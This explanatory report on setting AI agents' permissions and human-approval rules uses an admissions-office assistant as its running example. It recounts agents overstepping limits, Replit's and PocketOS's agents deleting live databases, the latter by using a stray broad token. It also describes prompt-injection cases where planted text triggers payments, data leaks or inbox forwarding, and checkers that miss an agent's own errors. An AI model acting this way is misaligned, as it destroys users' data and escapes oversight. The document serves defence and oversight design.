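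In the admissions office, the maximum rule makes the assistant ask permission for everything except catalogue searches. Officers would have to approve each summary they had just requested, and would soon approve such prompts without reading them, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

The targeted rule allows the summary because it depends on the combination of ratings. A medical certificate is dangerous to disclose, but here only the officer who asked will see it. If the assistant posts the same summary on an internal page that sixty staff can read, the ratings might be 1, 2 and 4. The average is 2.33, so the average rule lets the assistant go ahead, but the targeted rule requires it to ask first.

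The targeted rule is still rough because it makes the assistant ask before announcing that the office closes early on Friday, which could hardly hurt anyone. A plain list of actions gives almost the same answers. Stanford recommends human approval for external communications, publishing, deletions and updates to official records, among other things. In the admissions office, this list would cover the same three actions and the status change.

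### What the three criteria leave out

Even for a single action, several things matter that none of the three ratings captures.

Severity is the most obvious. IMDA treats scheduling as easy to reverse, but also warns that a medical appointment on the wrong date may affect a patient's health. Suppose an agent books a scan for 12 June instead of 12 May, and only the clinic's staff can see the booking until a letter goes out. The ratings would be 1, 1 and 4, so the agent could make the booking alone under the targeted rule. If somebody notices the mistake in late May, the clinic can correct the date in seconds, but the patient will already have gone weeks without a diagnosis.

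The ratings also don't account for how likely the assistant is to make a mistake. If it sends 200 decision letters a week and picks the wrong applicant once in 1,000 letters, one person gets the wrong letter about every five weeks. If it picks the wrong applicant once in 50 letters, four people get the wrong letter every week. The ratings are the same in both cases, although the second assistant is clearly unfit for the job.

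The ratings also don't record whether the principal wanted the action. A status change gets 1, 1 and 3 whether an officer asked for it or an applicant planted the instruction in a personal statement, and the targeted rule allows it either way. Costa and colleagues' trust labels can distinguish these cases.

A permission rule based only on the harm an action could do leaves out the harm done by waiting. Suppose the assistant discovers at two in the morning that the website gives the wrong deadline for transcripts. Publishing a correction is rated 4, 4 and 1, so the assistant has to wait for an officer while more applicants read the wrong date. Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there isn't enough time, requiring approval won't work, and the organisation has to either authorise a narrow action in advance or rule it out.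 The admissions office could allow the assistant to hide a page that contradicts the official calendar, as long as an officer can restore the page with one click.

Not acting has drawbacks even when nothing is urgent. Every approval takes an officer's time, and an applicant who waits an extra week for a decision may accept a place elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues note that for short, predictable tasks of little importance, negotiating and checking may take more effort than the task is worth.

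### Can anyone check the result?

The last missing factor is whether anyone can verify the result, and it needs more explanation because a check can be much weaker than it looks. Ghanem argues that a check is worth little if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the system it is checking, and measures this with a ratio:

ρ = P(escape) ÷ (P(error) × P(miss))

P(error) is how often the agent makes a mistake. P(miss) is how often the checker overlooks mistakes from another source, such as errors that a tester planted. P(escape) is how often the agent makes a mistake that the checker overlooks. If the agent and checker fail independently, ρ is 1.

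For example, suppose the assistant puts the wrong decision in 10% of draft letters and a checking program misses 20% of planted errors. If their failures are independent, 2% of letters go out with the wrong decision. If 6% actually do, ρ is 3, which means the checker misses the assistant's own errors three times as often as planted ones. That could happen if the same language model writes and checks the letters.

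Ghanem cites an experiment in which coding agents wrote 48 programs to the same specification. The programs often failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. But nobody has measured this effect across all three roles that Ghanem discusses (writing, defending and testing software), and Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis. A simple program that compares each letter with the officer's recorded decision avoids the problem because it isn't prone to the same errors as a language model, but it can't check whether the decision was right.

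### Adding the missing factors

Ghanem's own rule uses five properties: consequence, reversibility, urgency, verifiability and exposure to attackers. It sets conditions that an action must meet for each level of autonomy, rather than adding the properties up.

| Highest level allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The system acts alone, and people find out afterwards if at all | Undo is automatic and fast, the consequences are minor, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence |
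| The system acts within limits set in advance, and a person can halt it and audits a sample | Undo is easy or an independent check exists, and there is no time for human review; or the action fails only one of the conditions above |
| A person approves each action | The consequences are severe or undo is hard, and there is time for an informed review |
| The system only advises | No independent check exists, and the consequences are severe or attackers have a lot of influence |
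| Only people may act | The action changes the specification or the limits, accepts a remaining risk, replaces a model or switches off a safeguard |

If an action fits more than one row, the cautious choice is the lower level of autonomy. The level can change when the organisation improves its recovery procedures. For instance, a security system may disconnect a live server from the network within preset limits if someone has tested automatic restoration. Otherwise, a person must approve each disconnection.

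The rule gives different permissions to two versions of the status change, even though the tool call and its three ratings are the same in both. Suppose the database can restore an old status automatically. If the assistant copies a decision that an officer has recorded, a simple program can check the result and no applicant's text is involved. Only the consequences are serious, so the assistant may act within preset limits. But if the assistant works out the new status from the applicant's file, it may only advise, because no independent check can show whether the applicant deserves a place and the applicant wrote much of the text.

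Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of the five because it "converts an error into a cost". The misdated scan shows why consequence still needs its own rating, since a reversible error may still harm a patient's health. The framework is untested and covers only software security. Each organisation must also define "high" and "low" for itself, so two organisations that follow the framework may still disagree about the same action.

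### The case for three crude criteria

Adding factors makes a scheme more complete but harder to apply consistently. If two people agree on any given rating 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three ratings for 51% of actions, but on all twelve of Liu and colleagues' ratings for only 7% of agents. These figures exaggerate the difference, because real disagreements are rarely independent and many don't affect the final decision. But under a maximum rule, one stricter rating out of twelve can change the result.

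Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, and one of their examples shows the problem. They rate an agent that makes purchases and payments 1 for authority to act, which they define as only being able to read or advise. Authority to carry out transactions should get a 3, which would make the agent high-risk instead of medium-risk.

An organisation can also check much of each of the three ratings against facts. An officer can try to restore a test record, a mail system can count recipients, and a file may already have a sensitivity label. Severity and the likelihood of error depend more on judgment, and the person judging them may be the one who wants the agent to save time.

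Still, simple criteria don't guarantee agreement. Sufi's review of the tool registry left most R0 and R4 ratings alone but moved nearly every R1 tool across the line between acting alone and asking. People may agree easily about the extremes but not about the middle, where most of the difficult permissions are. They can also agree and be wrong, as when two clinics both rate a booking as reversible and overlook what happens to the patient.

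A reasonable compromise is to apply the targeted rule first and consider the missing factors only for the actions it allows. The admissions office would have three actions to examine, and one of them, the catalogue search, needs no further thought. For the other two, an officer can ask whether a mistake could do serious harm before anyone corrects it, whether text from outside could trigger the action, and whether anyone can check the result.

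| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Search the course catalogue | Alone |
| Summarise a file for one officer | Alone, but an officer reads the file itself before rejecting anyone |
| Change an applicant's status | Alone if it copies an officer's recorded decision; otherwise the assistant may only suggest a change |
| E-mail a decision to an applicant | Ask |
| Publish a notice on the website | Ask |
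| Delete withdrawn applicants' files | Ask |

The office should record the ratings and conditions behind each permission, because a change elsewhere can make the permission wrong. If the university updates the applicants' portal to show a new status immediately, the ratings for a status change go from 1, 1 and 3 to 4, 3 and 3, and the assistant has to ask even when it is copying an officer's decision.

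## Choosing what people still approve

The office has decided that its assistant must ask before it e-mails a decision, publishes a notice or deletes files. There are several ways to involve a person. An officer could write a notice and have the assistant check the dates, edit the assistant's draft, or read a finished notice and click "approve". An officer who only approves the finished notice controls much less of the result, and the approval protects nobody if the officer hasn't read the notice.

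### Five roles for the user

Engineers have ranked ways of dividing work between people and machines since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-point scale in a study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles. The scale runs from a person doing everything to the computer acting without consulting anyone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a shorter scale and names each level after the user's role.

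| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when called on, and may suggest actions | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share | Edits the plan, does some of the tasks and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice along the way | Gives preferences and feedback, but may be unable to take over |
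| Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Solves the problem, or says yes or no |
| Observer | Makes every decision itself | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off |

An agent asks a consultant for input, but asks an approver to confirm a decision it has already made. For example, if a user wants a report on the economic effects of generative AI, an agent that treats the user as a consultant asks what the report should contain, while one that treats the user as an approver settles on a casual, bullet-pointed document and then asks for confirmation.

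Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. The same model with the same tools could work at any of the five levels, and even a very capable agent can be built to stop before every step. They recommend the operator level for high-stakes expert work and the approver level for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. This differs from common practice, since organisations usually add approval prompts when the stakes are high.

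### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose a certificate that would tell other developers, and other agents, how independently an agent may act. It would state the highest level at which the agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer would obtain one as follows:

1. The developer gives an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, a working copy of the agent. With it comes an "autonomy case", which presents evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level.
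2. The outside body runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent behaves as the developer claims, the body issues the certificate. If not, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.
4. When the agent's tools, model or environment change, the developer applies again, although minor changes may get a quicker review.

The admissions assistant would therefore need a new certificate if the office gave it a deletion tool.

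To find an agent's level, the tester first lets it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it scores too low, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. But this test measures competence as well as independence. A clumsy agent that never asks for anything could fail the early rounds and be rated less autonomous than a skilled one, even though it is more dangerous.

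### Setting the level for each action

A single level for a whole agent hides the differences between its actions. In a 2012 report on military systems, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy, partly because they suggest that a vehicle works at one level for an entire mission. Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argued in 2013 that autonomy isn't a single quantity, since a machine may manage one task alone and need constant help with another. If the admissions office labelled its assistant "approver", the label would show that officers approve something, but not whether they approve the deletions or the catalogue searches.

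The best response is to set the autonomy level separately for each action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes how a checkpoint, a fixed pause in the workflow, moves an agent towards the approver level at that step only. The alternative is escalation, in which the agent decides when to stop and ask. Escalation suits work where nobody can predict which cases will be difficult, but it depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. Some evidence suggests that agents can do this. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but conceded that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. A checkpoint is therefore safer for letters and deletions.

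*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* also treats reversibility as a property of the action, not of who authorises it. An officer's approval gives the office a chance to stop a deletion, but it doesn't make deleted files easier to recover. For that, the office has to change the tool. The paper's scale of agency puts final submissions and payments at the highest level, with drafts and pending records one level below. If the assistant can only create pending letters, a bad one is easy to correct until an officer sends it.

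For the admissions office, the roles might be as follows. "Observer" is used in the paper's looser sense, so the officer can step in as well as switch the assistant off.

| Action | Officer's role | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Search the course catalogue | Observer | Nothing, unless a result looks wrong |
| Summarise a file for one officer | Observer | Reads the file itself before rejecting anyone |
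| Change an applicant's status to match a recorded decision | Observer | Checks a sample of changes each week |
| Change an applicant's status in any other way | Operator | Makes the change, perhaps after a suggestion from the assistant |
| E-mail a decision to an applicant | Approver | Reads the letter and approves or rejects it |
| Publish a notice on the website | Collaborator | Edits the assistant's draft before it goes up |
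| Delete withdrawn applicants' files | Approver | Compares the names with the list of withdrawals |

The notice gets a collaborator because the office publishes only a few, and someone who edits a text has to read it.

The office should write these roles down as instructions, because their names alone don't make them clear. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, planned to use the five roles in a survey of programmers, but people in the pilot found them difficult and slow to interpret. The researchers switched to a plain scale that ran from close supervision to independent work.

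Their results also suggest that people who set an agent's autonomy themselves don't match it to the task. The 203 programmers rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. Differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Most of the variation came from neither, so the same person may well allow more autonomy in some activities than in others. But the programmers agreed little about which activities deserved caution, so an office that leaves the choice to each officer will probably end up with inconsistent policies.

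### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, and her co-authors argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. Their main reason was that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. They argued that semi-autonomous agents, which leave room for meaningful human oversight, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

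*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a later paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), explains why testing an agent beforehand can't replace a person. Agents choose their own steps, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, let alone test them all. Checking only the finished work also misses errors, and it comes too late to prevent any irreversible actions.

Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of an agent that a person only observes may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They see two possible exceptions: when the agent works in a closed environment and its mistakes can't affect anything outside it, and when the material is so complex that a person who intervenes makes the result worse. Emergencies also pose a difficulty, because an agent that has to wait for a person may act too late.

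Mitchell and colleagues argue in a later paper that supervising an agent wears down the attention and skill that good supervision requires, or, in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, keeping a person in charge gives much less protection than it seems to. They conclude that developers and employers must do more to support overseers, for instance by having them regularly do the underlying work without AI.

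The 2025 argument is most convincing for agents that can take many kinds of action when no one can intervene. It gives no strong reason to supervise every action, so an organisation can accept it and still let an agent do a lot of routine work unattended. The admissions assistant, for example, can search the catalogue alone without being fully autonomous, because officers keep control of the letters, notices and deletions.

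### How much people let agents do

Anthropic's February 2026 study, which estimated that only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, also measured how closely people supervise agents. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents of Anthropic's business customers, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls.

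These figures are uncertain because a Claude model made all the ratings, and privacy rules stopped Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. When they tested the method on internal data, the model was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the calls may also have been tests, and agents that make many calls count for more. The percentages don't show whether people were supervising the roughly 8,000 irreversible actions or mostly the harmless ones.

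Anthropic had a clearer view of how people used Claude Code, because it could follow whole sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

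Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. New users start with approval switched on by default, and some may take a while to change the setting. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of this is ordinary steering, which is weak evidence of whether users would catch a dangerous action.

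Watching also works only if there is time to intervene. A programmer can stop an agent during a bad edit and restore the file, but an officer who sees the assistant send a rejection to the wrong applicant can stop only the next letter. Anthropic, which sells the agents, warns against rules that make people approve every action, because they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That is a good argument for monitoring actions instead of approving each one, but only when someone can undo them.

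### Do people read what they approve?

People who carefully review the code their agents write do not always review the agents' actions closely before approving them. Wu and colleagues asked their 203 programmers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36%, and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

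Programmers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Programmers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did.

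The survey has clear limits. People described their own habits, and approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought is often sensible. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask which actions people had approved in advance through their settings. They recruited partly through social media and had to discard 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had answered suspiciously fast. But the results fit those of an independent study. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

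In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. They already seem to apply something like the criteria of reversibility and data sensitivity, at least by their own account.

An experiment gives better evidence of what people do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the day's tasks required.

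One group decided on each action separately and allowed 40% of the seven overreaching ones. A second group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time. Overall, the second group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the first.

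Some of these approvals were reasonable. In the group that approved every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. But 35% of the same group let it read private messages. The participants had nothing of their own at stake. Yan also added people to the group with rules after the original random assignment, although the result was similar without them.

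The experiment shows a weakness of "ask" as a seemingly cautious compromise. It only postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be inclined to say yes. All the private-data actions in the simulated day were unnecessary, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without any loss, but only 10 of 35 people chose that rule. If the admissions assistant never needs to open the folder of medical certificates, the office should forbid it to do so rather than make officers refuse each time.

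### Approval fatigue

People tend to pay less attention to each approval request as the requests pile up, which researchers call approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identify it as a core vulnerability of human oversight. Anthropic has responded by replacing approval prompts with a model judge that checks tool calls.

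Anthropic's test with dangerous commands comes closest to measuring fatigue directly. People blocked those commands less often later in a session. A cleaner experiment would randomly give some people many requests and others few, then compare how often each group misses the same dangerous one. Yan's sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so they can't show how people behave after weeks of prompts.

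Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to work out what fatigue would mean for permission rules. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, C, and then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request number *n* is:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions that a programming agent might take, most of them chosen to be difficult. Asking about all of them let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy asked about 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. It allowed some dangerous actions without asking, but the reviewer was fresher for the rest.

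This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted the formula to real people. Turan says that a study doing so would be the first for the review of agents' actions. A real reviewer also makes mistakes when fresh, and may recover after a break. The simulation is still useful because it shows that an unnecessary question uses up attention the reviewer may need for a later one.

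The admissions office might send 200 decision letters a week, or 40 each working day. If officers also had to approve summaries and routine status changes, the letters would be hard to notice among requests that rarely matter. The office can let the summaries and status changes go ahead without approval and divide the letters among several officers so that nobody has to read all 40 in one sitting.

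### What an approval screen must show

Even an alert person can't make a good decision if the approval prompt leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the file contains.

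*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a better approval screen helps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that describes only this step gives no reason to refuse.

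The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four screens, each adding something to the one before. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
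| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the gain from rearranging it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the rearranged screen reduced unsafe approvals by about 8 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. When the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

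Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were also much better placed to catch unsafe requests than a busy officer. With the plainest screen they refused 45% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The studies differ in many ways, but the volunteers had nothing else to do and half the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to finish some programming, and dangerous commands were rare and unexpected. The better screens also took about twice as long to read as the plainest one, so it isn't practical for an organisation to show them for every request.

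Hossain and colleagues' design principles, together with the three criteria, suggest what an officer should see before approving a decision letter:

- **The instruction:** what an officer originally asked for, in the same words.
- **The exact action:** the full letter, any attachments and every recipient, taken from the software's records and not from the assistant's description.
- **The combined effect:** one sentence such as "This letter rejects an applicant whose recorded decision is an offer."
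- **The way back:** whether anyone can undo the action, who that is and how long they have. For a letter, the screen should say plainly that nobody can.
- **The evidence:** links to the records behind these statements, with a clear mark where something is missing.

The approval should apply only to what the officer saw. If the assistant changes the address or the text afterwards, it has to ask again.

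People may also pay more attention when they have something concrete to inspect. In Wu and colleagues' survey, programmers who examined line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to carelessly approve destructive commands or requests to read sensitive files. For the status change, a screen that shows "under review → offer" is easier to check than a paragraph about updating a record.

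Officers also need more options than yes and no. Amazon's Bedrock service, which the *Singapore Consensus* describes, offers simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a separate procedure that lets a person change an action's details before it runs. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people reject either a single action or the whole approach. If an officer refuses to let the assistant delete a file, the refusal should make clear whether the assistant should pick a different file or stop deleting things.

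### How to spot rubber-stamping

People may stop reading an agent's requests even though a rule still requires their approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent whose reviewers approve everything as a formality has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. It lists the evidence an organisation should collect to show that reviewers actually assess requests, including how long they take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

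Response times are the easiest to collect. If a letter takes 40 seconds to read and an officer approves each one in five, the officer isn't reading them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complicated. A long response time is weak evidence that the officer read the letter, though, because they may have opened the request and then answered the phone.

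The override rate, the share of proposals that people reject or change, is harder to interpret. A low rate could mean that officers have stopped looking or that the assistant makes few mistakes. An independent audit helps to distinguish the two. Suppose an audit finds the wrong decision in 2% of the assistant's draft letters. Officers who read 200 letters should reject or change about four. If they approve all 200 unchanged, either they are missing errors or the batch contained none, and the probability of an error-free batch is only about 2%.

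The most direct way to test whether officers catch errors is to plant some. The office could occasionally slip in a letter with the wrong decision, while making sure that the software can't send it even if an officer approves it. An officer who catches ten out of ten planted errors could still be missing as many as one real error in four, at 95% confidence, so the office should pool results over months or across the team. The planted errors should also resemble the assistant's real ones, since officers may learn to spot obvious fakes.

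Mitchell and colleagues warn that collecting this evidence is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the evidence to judge staff performance. People who know they are being timed may also wait a few seconds before clicking, which improves the figures without making the review more careful. The office can reduce both problems by using the results to adjust the workload rather than to rank officers.

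If officers miss planted errors, telling them to concentrate is unlikely to be enough. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and removing targets that reward speed. They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's proposal. The admissions office already does this, since an officer records a decision before the assistant drafts the letter. If errors still get through, the office should treat the letters as if the assistant were sending them alone. Officers would then have to go back to sending the letters themselves, because nobody can recall a letter.

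## Enforcing the decision with limited access and sandboxes

The simplest way to apply the office's decisions is to write them into the assistant's instructions, for example "Never delete a file without an officer's approval." But the model's actions also depend on everything else it reads, including text that applicants wrote. If the assistant's account allows deletion, the database will carry out a deletion call even if it violates those instructions.

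Replit's agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. IMDA warns that agents may bypass or "forget" safeguards written into a prompt, and recommends access controls that stop a tool from running at all. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that buys a flight. Storing your credit card with a booking service that enforces a spending limit is safer than giving the agent the card number and telling it to stay within a budget, because the limit holds even if the agent misreads its instructions or somebody tricks it.

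### Least privilege

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege for computer systems, under which every program gets only the permissions it needs for its job. The principle is harder to follow with agents because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, agents are valuable for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them many tools and broad credentials at the start.

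An organisation can limit which tools an agent can use, how it uses them and what they return. The admissions office could hide the deletion tool except during a monthly clean-up, and switch off e-mail while the assistant summarises files. It could restrict the arguments of a tool call, so that an assistant working on one applicant can't open another's file. It could also have a status lookup return only a name and a status instead of the whole record. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. That rule sets a sensible maximum, but an agent working on a single task needs far less access than an officer has.

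In April 2026, a programming agent used one broad credential to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software manages car rentals. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had run into a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. According to Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, it found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file and deleted the data with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

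Techzine reports that PocketOS had intended the token for a limited function. Railway says that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that narrower tokens were available, including ones for a single project or environment. A token limited to the staging environment would have stopped the call even if the agent had made the same mistake. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* takes its title from a statement the agent made afterward, in which it acknowledged the instructions it had violated.

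### The confused deputy

Nobody attacked PocketOS's agent, but an attacker can also use an agent's permissions without stealing any credentials. This is an old problem in computer security. In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler could write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same folder and which the user had no right to change. The compiler did have that right, so it overwrote the file.

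Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It holds authority from one party, acts for another, and can't determine which authority to use for which request. Surapani and colleagues describe the equivalent for agents. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains a planted request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user wanted only a summary. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, since it can't detect that a stranger's e-mail prompted the call.

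Hardy's solution was the capability, which combines the name of an object with the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a right to write to the output file, and nobody could pass on a right to the billing file without having one. For agents, this works only if people pass on fewer rights than they have. Officers may change any applicant's status, so if the assistant gets all of an officer's rights when it summarises a file, a planted instruction can still make it change the status. The assistant should receive only the right to read that file.

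### A token for one letter

A capability token is a digital credential that gives its holder a specific right. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that each capability specify the resource, the operation, limits on the operation's arguments, an expiry time, whether the holder may pass the right on, and any approval required.

Suppose that an officer approves a decision letter at ten in the morning. A token for "e-mail this one applicant, once, today" would work as follows:

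1. A permission service outside the model checks that the officer may approve such letters. It then issues a token that lets this assistant send this text to this address, once, before midnight. The service signs the token digitally, so any later change to it is detectable.
2. The assistant requests the e-mail tool, and the request goes to a mail gateway together with the token.
3. The gateway checks the signature, the sender, the address, the text, the time and the number of uses left.
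4. If everything matches, the gateway sends the letter and records that the token is spent. A second attempt fails, and so does an attempt to write to a different applicant.
5. If the assistant never sends the letter, the token stops working at midnight. An officer who notices a mistake before the letter goes out can cancel the token.

The gateway has to keep the count itself, because anyone who sees a token can copy it. Someone who copied this token could at most send the right letter to the right applicant, whereas the mailbox password would let them read years of correspondence and write to anybody until someone changed it.

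Many services let a user grant an app limited access through OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. For example, the permission "email.send" lets an app send mail but not read it. However, Surapani and colleagues note that ordinary permissions like this don't specify the recipient, the content or the task. The office would probably need its own gateway in front of the mail system to restrict the agent to writing to one applicant.

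The gateway should also hold the mailbox password, so that the model never sees it. In the design proposed in *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the model can only propose actions, and a separate program carries out those with a valid token. The program refuses a token if the relevant facts have changed since it was issued. If an officer changed the decision about the applicant at eleven, the program would refuse the token issued at ten and would not send the old letter.

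Terminal 3, a data-privacy firm in Hong Kong featured in IMDA's framework, limits a payroll agent in a similar way. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer in total. Salaries and bank details stay in protected hardware, and the agent receives only reference numbers. IMDA published the firm's description without error rates.

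### Proving who gave permission

Inside one office, the gateway can already identify who issued a token, but an outside service needs more information. South and colleagues propose credentials that let the service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed. The credentials build on OAuth and a related login standard, so services wouldn't have to start from scratch.

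Agents often log in as their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes this impersonation from delegation, in which the access token names both the user and the agent. If the admissions assistant used an officer's login, the university's records would show only that the officer had changed a status. With both names in the token, an investigator could see that the assistant had made the change on the officer's behalf.

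*Provable Authority* (2026) adds a check immediately before the transaction. The system looks up the agent's authority in the organisation's current records and reserves the amount against limits on each transaction and on the total. It issues a single-use credential only after both steps. These proposals would make it easier to find out whose authority an agent used, but they would stop attacks only to the extent that the credentials carry narrow permissions.

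### Progent writes the limits for each task

Somebody has to write these permissions, and an officer who types "deal with the people who withdrew this week" hasn't specified any tools or recipients. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the rules for each task and update them as the agent works. Their example is a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list that Alice has e-mailed:

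1. The initial rules let the agent search for Alice's e-mail. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent e-mails on Slack. The agent now needs more tools, so the model proposes looser rules, which require approval.
3. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model tightens the rules so that messages can go only to that person. Tightening needs no approval.
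4. One of the e-mails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send e-mail.

The planted text might also trick the model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding. To catch this, a conventional logic program compares the old and new rules and identifies any change that would let the agent do more. The model can't make such a change without approval.

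Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another set of injection attacks. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, which suggests that the system would rarely interrupt people.

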